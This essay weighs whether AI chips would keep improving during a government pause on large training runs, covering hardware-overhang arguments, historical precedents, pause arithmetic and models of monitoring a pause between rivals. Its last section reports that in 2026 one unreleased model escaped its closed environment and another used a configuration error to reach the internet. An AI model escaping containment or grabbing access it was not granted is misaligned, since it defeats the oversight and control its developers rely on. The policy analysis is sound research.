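Having several suppliers protects a technology if one of them stops. Solar knowledge survived the American retreat because companies in Japan and Germany were already using it, and because Siemens could buy a working factory. By contrast, nobody else made Fogbank or the Saturn V. Having a single supplier can also be an advantage. South Korea's one utility may have kept costs low because it gained all the country's experience itself, but that advantage lasts only as long as it keeps building.

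Having several buyers helps a technology most when they buy for different reasons. Calculator makers wanted solar cells when governments had lost interest, and a weapons programme paid for a fusion experiment that an energy programme might not have funded. Steady demand preserves skills but does not necessarily produce progress. Government contracts kept American rockets in production for decades, for example, but gave suppliers little reason to make launches cheaper.

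A technology's inputs can keep improving while it is out of favour if healthy industries also use them. For years, solar manufacturers used silicon that chipmakers had rejected, and fusion companies now benefit from other buyers' demand for superconducting tape. Nuclear builders had fewer such inputs. Around 2008, Japan Steel Works was practically the only company that could forge the main vessel of the largest reactors in one piece, and few customers outside the nuclear industry needed forgings that large.

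ASML is the only supplier of the EUV machines used in advanced chipmaking, so if it stopped making them entirely, restarting could be very hard. But phone and computer makers also need chips made with these machines. If AI companies stopped buying, those orders would keep at least some of ASML's engineers in practice.

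## Whether chips would keep improving during a pause in AI development

A government that stopped AI companies from training larger models would restrict the customers who buy most of the world's AI chips. Opponents of such a pause often assume that chips would keep improving anyway. If they did, developers would have far more computing power when the pause ended, and their models might improve very suddenly. Computing power that builds up unused during a pause is usually called a hardware overhang.

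### The case against pausing

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argues that chips would keep improving during a pause. Governments would find it hard to stop chip research, because gamers, scientists and many companies use the same chips, and most proposals for a pause don't try to. Computation per dollar would therefore keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, and would be 16 times as high after ten years. If governments then ended the pause all at once, developers could immediately train much larger models for the same money.

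Belrose considers sudden jumps dangerous because developers learn how models misbehave by testing them, and fix the faults before training the next one. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, they can also use models they already trust to check the new one. After a jump, they would have no models of intermediate capability to do this. They would also have spent the pause testing safety methods on old models, which might teach them little about much more capable ones. Ending the ban gradually would make the jump smaller but wouldn't remove it.

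All of this depends on chips improving at the usual rate while AI companies buy fewer of them. The trend from 2006 to 2021 shows that chips can improve while AI is a small part of the market, but not how they would improve after AI spending fell. Even so, the assumption is common. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* attributes a 30% annual fall in the price of computation to "the general march of technology".

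The commenter on *Against Argument from Overhang Risk* who expected 64 times as much computation per dollar after three years also expected algorithms to improve 64-fold and companies to double their spending on the largest run every year. The first run after the pause would then be in effect 32,000 times as large as the last one before it. If computation per dollar instead grew 3.3-fold over the three years and algorithms improved threefold a year, the same calculation would give about 700. Even 700 is probably too high, since investors would have to keep doubling their budgets for runs that the law didn't allow.

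Zach Stein-Perlman describes two extremes in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. After a pause, developers might catch up completely to where they would have been, or they might resume at their old speed, in which case a two-year pause would leave them permanently two years behind. He expects something in between. A very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, and a developer that releases no new models also earns less and attracts fewer researchers.

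### Looking for precedents

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. He went through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 series, most of them on costs and production, and a set of 21 case studies of technological progress. He wanted examples in which steady progress stopped for an outside reason, an important input kept improving, and the technology then quickly returned to its old trend.

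The nearest match was the land speed record, which had risen steadily until the Second World War diverted industry in 1939. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and large gains came only in 1963, when a jet car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Even this example is weak, because few people spent much money on the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car sooner.

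Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators looked more like an overhang on a graph, but the pauses had technical causes. The performance of optical cables, measured as bandwidth times distance, stalled and then jumped back to its trend. Engineers had to make three changes at once to get from the third generation of cables to the fourth, whereas most other generations needed only one. The record energy of particle accelerators went through three similar cycles between about 1930 and 2010. Each time, physicists got smaller and smaller gains from one design until they had a better one.

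Heninger also considered Prohibition, the United States' ban on alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Producers abroad kept working during the ban, and American industry in general became more efficient. He couldn't find comparable costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which suggests that alcohol didn't suddenly become much cheaper, though the Depression could also explain the difference.

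In most of the other data, growth after a pause was no faster than before. Heninger concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate, much as advocates of nuclear power expect deregulation to bring costs back to 1960s levels but not to restore the old trend. His search is a good reason not to treat a rebound as the normal result of a pause, but it is weak evidence about AI in particular, because he found so few pauses with an outside cause that he had hardly any chances to see a rebound.

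The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is another possible precedent. The great powers largely stopped building battleships under the treaty, while aircraft kept improving. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the US Navy later grew enormously and came to rely on aircraft carriers. But by then it was preparing for and then fighting a war, so its growth mainly shows the effect of wartime spending.

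### Why a rebound may be rare

Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative. One is that temporary bans tend to last, because the people who won the ban are still there when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. When governments or scientists lift a ban, they often replace it with stricter rules than existed before it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974.

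Bans also dispel hype. Investors would reasonably doubt that a five-year ban would end on time, and would move their money to other industries. They could return quickly after the ban, but researchers who had changed careers and students who had chosen other subjects could not. Under this explanation, a developer might end a pause with excellent chips but too little money and too few people to use them well.

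Heninger's remaining explanation is that an overhang builds up only if the input keeps improving, and a pause in AI development reduces demand for its input, chips. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a halt in car racing did not slow engine research. But when Heninger wrote, AI was already one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs.

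### Is computing power the exception?

The main reply came from the reader of AI Impacts' blog who expected computation to keep getting cheaper during a pause. The reader wrote that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so they have nothing to catch up with after a pause. AI may be different because it might be limited by computing power.

Computing power may well be what holds AI back, since developers can turn extra computation into better models fairly directly. The expectation that computing power would keep getting cheaper during a pause has become harder to defend since 2023, because chipmakers now depend far more on AI customers. However, far more people now pay to use AI, so a ban on training would leave more chip demand in place than it would have in 2023.

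*Against Argument from Overhang Risk* treats the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence that manufacturers were cautious about expanding even in a boom, and would be more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying. The commenter disagreed, blaming the shortage on physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories and on Nvidia's power to restrict supply and charge more. Another commenter said that existing commitments would keep chip research going for a few years. That is probably right, but it matters less in a long pause.

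### A five-year pause

Suppose governments ban larger training runs for five years, and a developer then spends as much on its first run after the ban as on its last run before it. If computation per dollar grows 40% a year, the new run can be 5.4 times as large (1.4^5). If weak chip sales slow that growth to about 18% a year, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, the new run can be only 2.3 times as large. If growth stays at the old rate for three years because of chips already in development, then slows for two, the new run can be 3.8 times as large.

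Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would raise it about 3,100-fold in five years without a pause. At that rate, the 5.4-fold gain equals about 12 months of growth and the 2.3-fold gain about six. The developer would make up at most a year in one step and remain at least four years behind where it would have been without the pause. If budgets were reaching their limits and training compute would otherwise have grown only threefold a year, the 5.4-fold gain would equal 18 months of growth.

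Companies would also install chips for other uses during the pause, and developers could rent or buy some of them when it ended. The table below assumes that the world's AI computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, that no chips wear out, and that the largest training run uses the same share of the total before and after the pause.

| Yearly spending on AI chips during the pause | Yearly growth in computation per dollar | World's AI computing power after five years | Normal growth in training compute that this equals |
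|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 50% a year | 40% | 47-fold | 29 months |
| Stays flat | 40% | 10-fold | 17 months |
| Stays flat | 18% | 6-fold | 13 months |
| Halves at once | 18% | 3.6-fold | 9 months |
| Falls by 90% at once | 18% | 1.5-fold | 3 months |

Companies' spending on chips matters more here than how fast the chips improve. A developer could also take a larger share of the total supply of chips, and each doubling of its share would add about five months. But it would have to outbid the customers who were using those chips, and some of the chips might be badly suited to training.

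Better algorithms could add more to a jump than better chips. If researchers kept tripling the efficiency of algorithms every year, it would grow 243-fold in five years. They would struggle to do that without large training runs to test their ideas, though a ban that covered only the largest runs would leave most small experiments legal. Even a tenfold gain would exceed the 5.4-fold gain from chips.

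*Against Argument from Overhang Risk* suggests that safety researchers lose time only if developers pass through a range of abilities faster after a pause than they would have without it. If models jump ahead by one year of progress when the pause ends, researchers lose at most one year of work with gradually improving models and gain about four years before the most capable models arrive. The jump is therefore a poor argument against pausing unless the lost year is far more valuable than the others. Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable when models are close to being very dangerous, so a pause starting then could have a worse trade-off.

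### What each kind of halt does to chip orders

A ban on all training would free the chips that developers now use for research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading developer uses half of its computing power to improve its models and the other half to serve customers. If it used all of its chips to serve customers, it could double its services without buying any more. With customers' use growing 2.5-fold a year, it would need no new chips for about nine months. After that, its orders would depend on how many people wanted a model that had stopped improving. Investors who had paid for data centres because they expected much better models might pull out at once, and chip spending could fall by half or more.

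Chip orders would hold up much better if governments banned only the largest training runs and let companies keep improving and selling AI services. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes something similar in its Plan A. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could produce years of economic growth under the plan, but would need more data centres to do so. Spending on chips might then keep rising, as in the first row of the table. A pause that does less harm to the AI business is therefore likely to leave a larger overhang.

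Other proposals address this by restricting chips too. *We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a pause that would ideally also stop companies from building more of the hardware. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, which two of them explain in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and would instead make chips that can only run approved ones. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint by members of the same group, adds that the old chips would gradually go out of use.

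The hardwired pause would keep chip factories busy, so manufacturing processes would keep improving. Orders might even increase while companies replaced their old chips. The replacements could include chips with a single model built permanently into their circuits. Few companies want such chips now because better models soon appear, but they would be a safer purchase during a pause. After the pause, developers couldn't use the manufacturing improvements for training until someone had designed and made new training chips, which would probably take years.

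A market crash could cut chip orders as much as a strict ban, but training AI models would still be legal. Developers with money could buy chips from bankrupt rivals and use them immediately. Chips and models would probably both improve more slowly, but developers wouldn't accumulate computing power that the law stopped them from using. A crash would therefore be useful evidence of how chip progress responds to money, but not of how suddenly AI would improve after a ban ended.

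### A pause between rivals

More computing power also makes a pause harder to enforce. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries agree to stop, and one of them is six months behind the other. The follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it secretly resumes at the start, but less than six months if it waits two years, because it has more chips by then. The longer the follower waits, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

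In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months. Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040. However, Gan assumes that the countries' computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. If the pause reduced chip orders so that computing power doubled only once a year, monitoring would become too expensive in month 38 at the earliest.

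Gan's other paper shows how growth in computing power could shorten the delay from a pause. It describes an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. In its model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If developers pause for a year at the start and resume with four times as many chips, the period ends about five months late. It ends about eight months late if they have twice as many chips, and twelve months late if they have no more than before.

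Catching up quickly lowers the risk of catastrophe in this scenario by about five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, because developers spend less time running dangerous models they can't fully control. But Gan assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how much stronger it is, not on how fast developers get there. People who worry about an overhang think speed itself is dangerous, so they have no reason to accept this result. Even on Gan's assumptions, a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

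### Overhang as a reason to hurry

Some people have used the overhang argument to support developing AI as fast as possible. They argue that if the most capable models appear while computing power is scarce, running one will take a large share of the world's chips, so nobody will suddenly be able to run thousands of copies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*.

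Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model which took much of the world's computing power to run might still invent better algorithms and chips, soon making it possible to run thousands of faster copies. If the model needs that much computing power only for training, the same chips can run copies as soon as training ends. A reader of AI Impacts guessed that OpenAI used about 10,000 graphics chips to train its GPT-4 model but needs only about eight to run it. On those figures, the training chips could run 1,250 copies. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that building capable models sooner does nothing to solve the main problem, which is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably care about what its designers want.

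They add that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His example weakens the case for hurrying, because if spending on AI increases the supply of chips, a race adds to the computing power it was supposed to use up. These are strong objections to speeding AI up, but they don't show that a jump after a pause would be harmless.

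### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. In August, it paused training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. That pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, another model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

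These pauses can't show whether chips would improve without spending on AI, because that spending continued. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose by about a fifth in the quarter that included both pauses. OpenAI's rivals could continue training, and a company that expects to resume within weeks has little reason to cancel orders for chips it will need next year.

The pauses were also far too short for an overhang to build up. If computation per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, it rises by about 1% in 11 days. A real test would need a pause long enough for AI companies to cut their orders and for any loss of research to affect the chips on sale.
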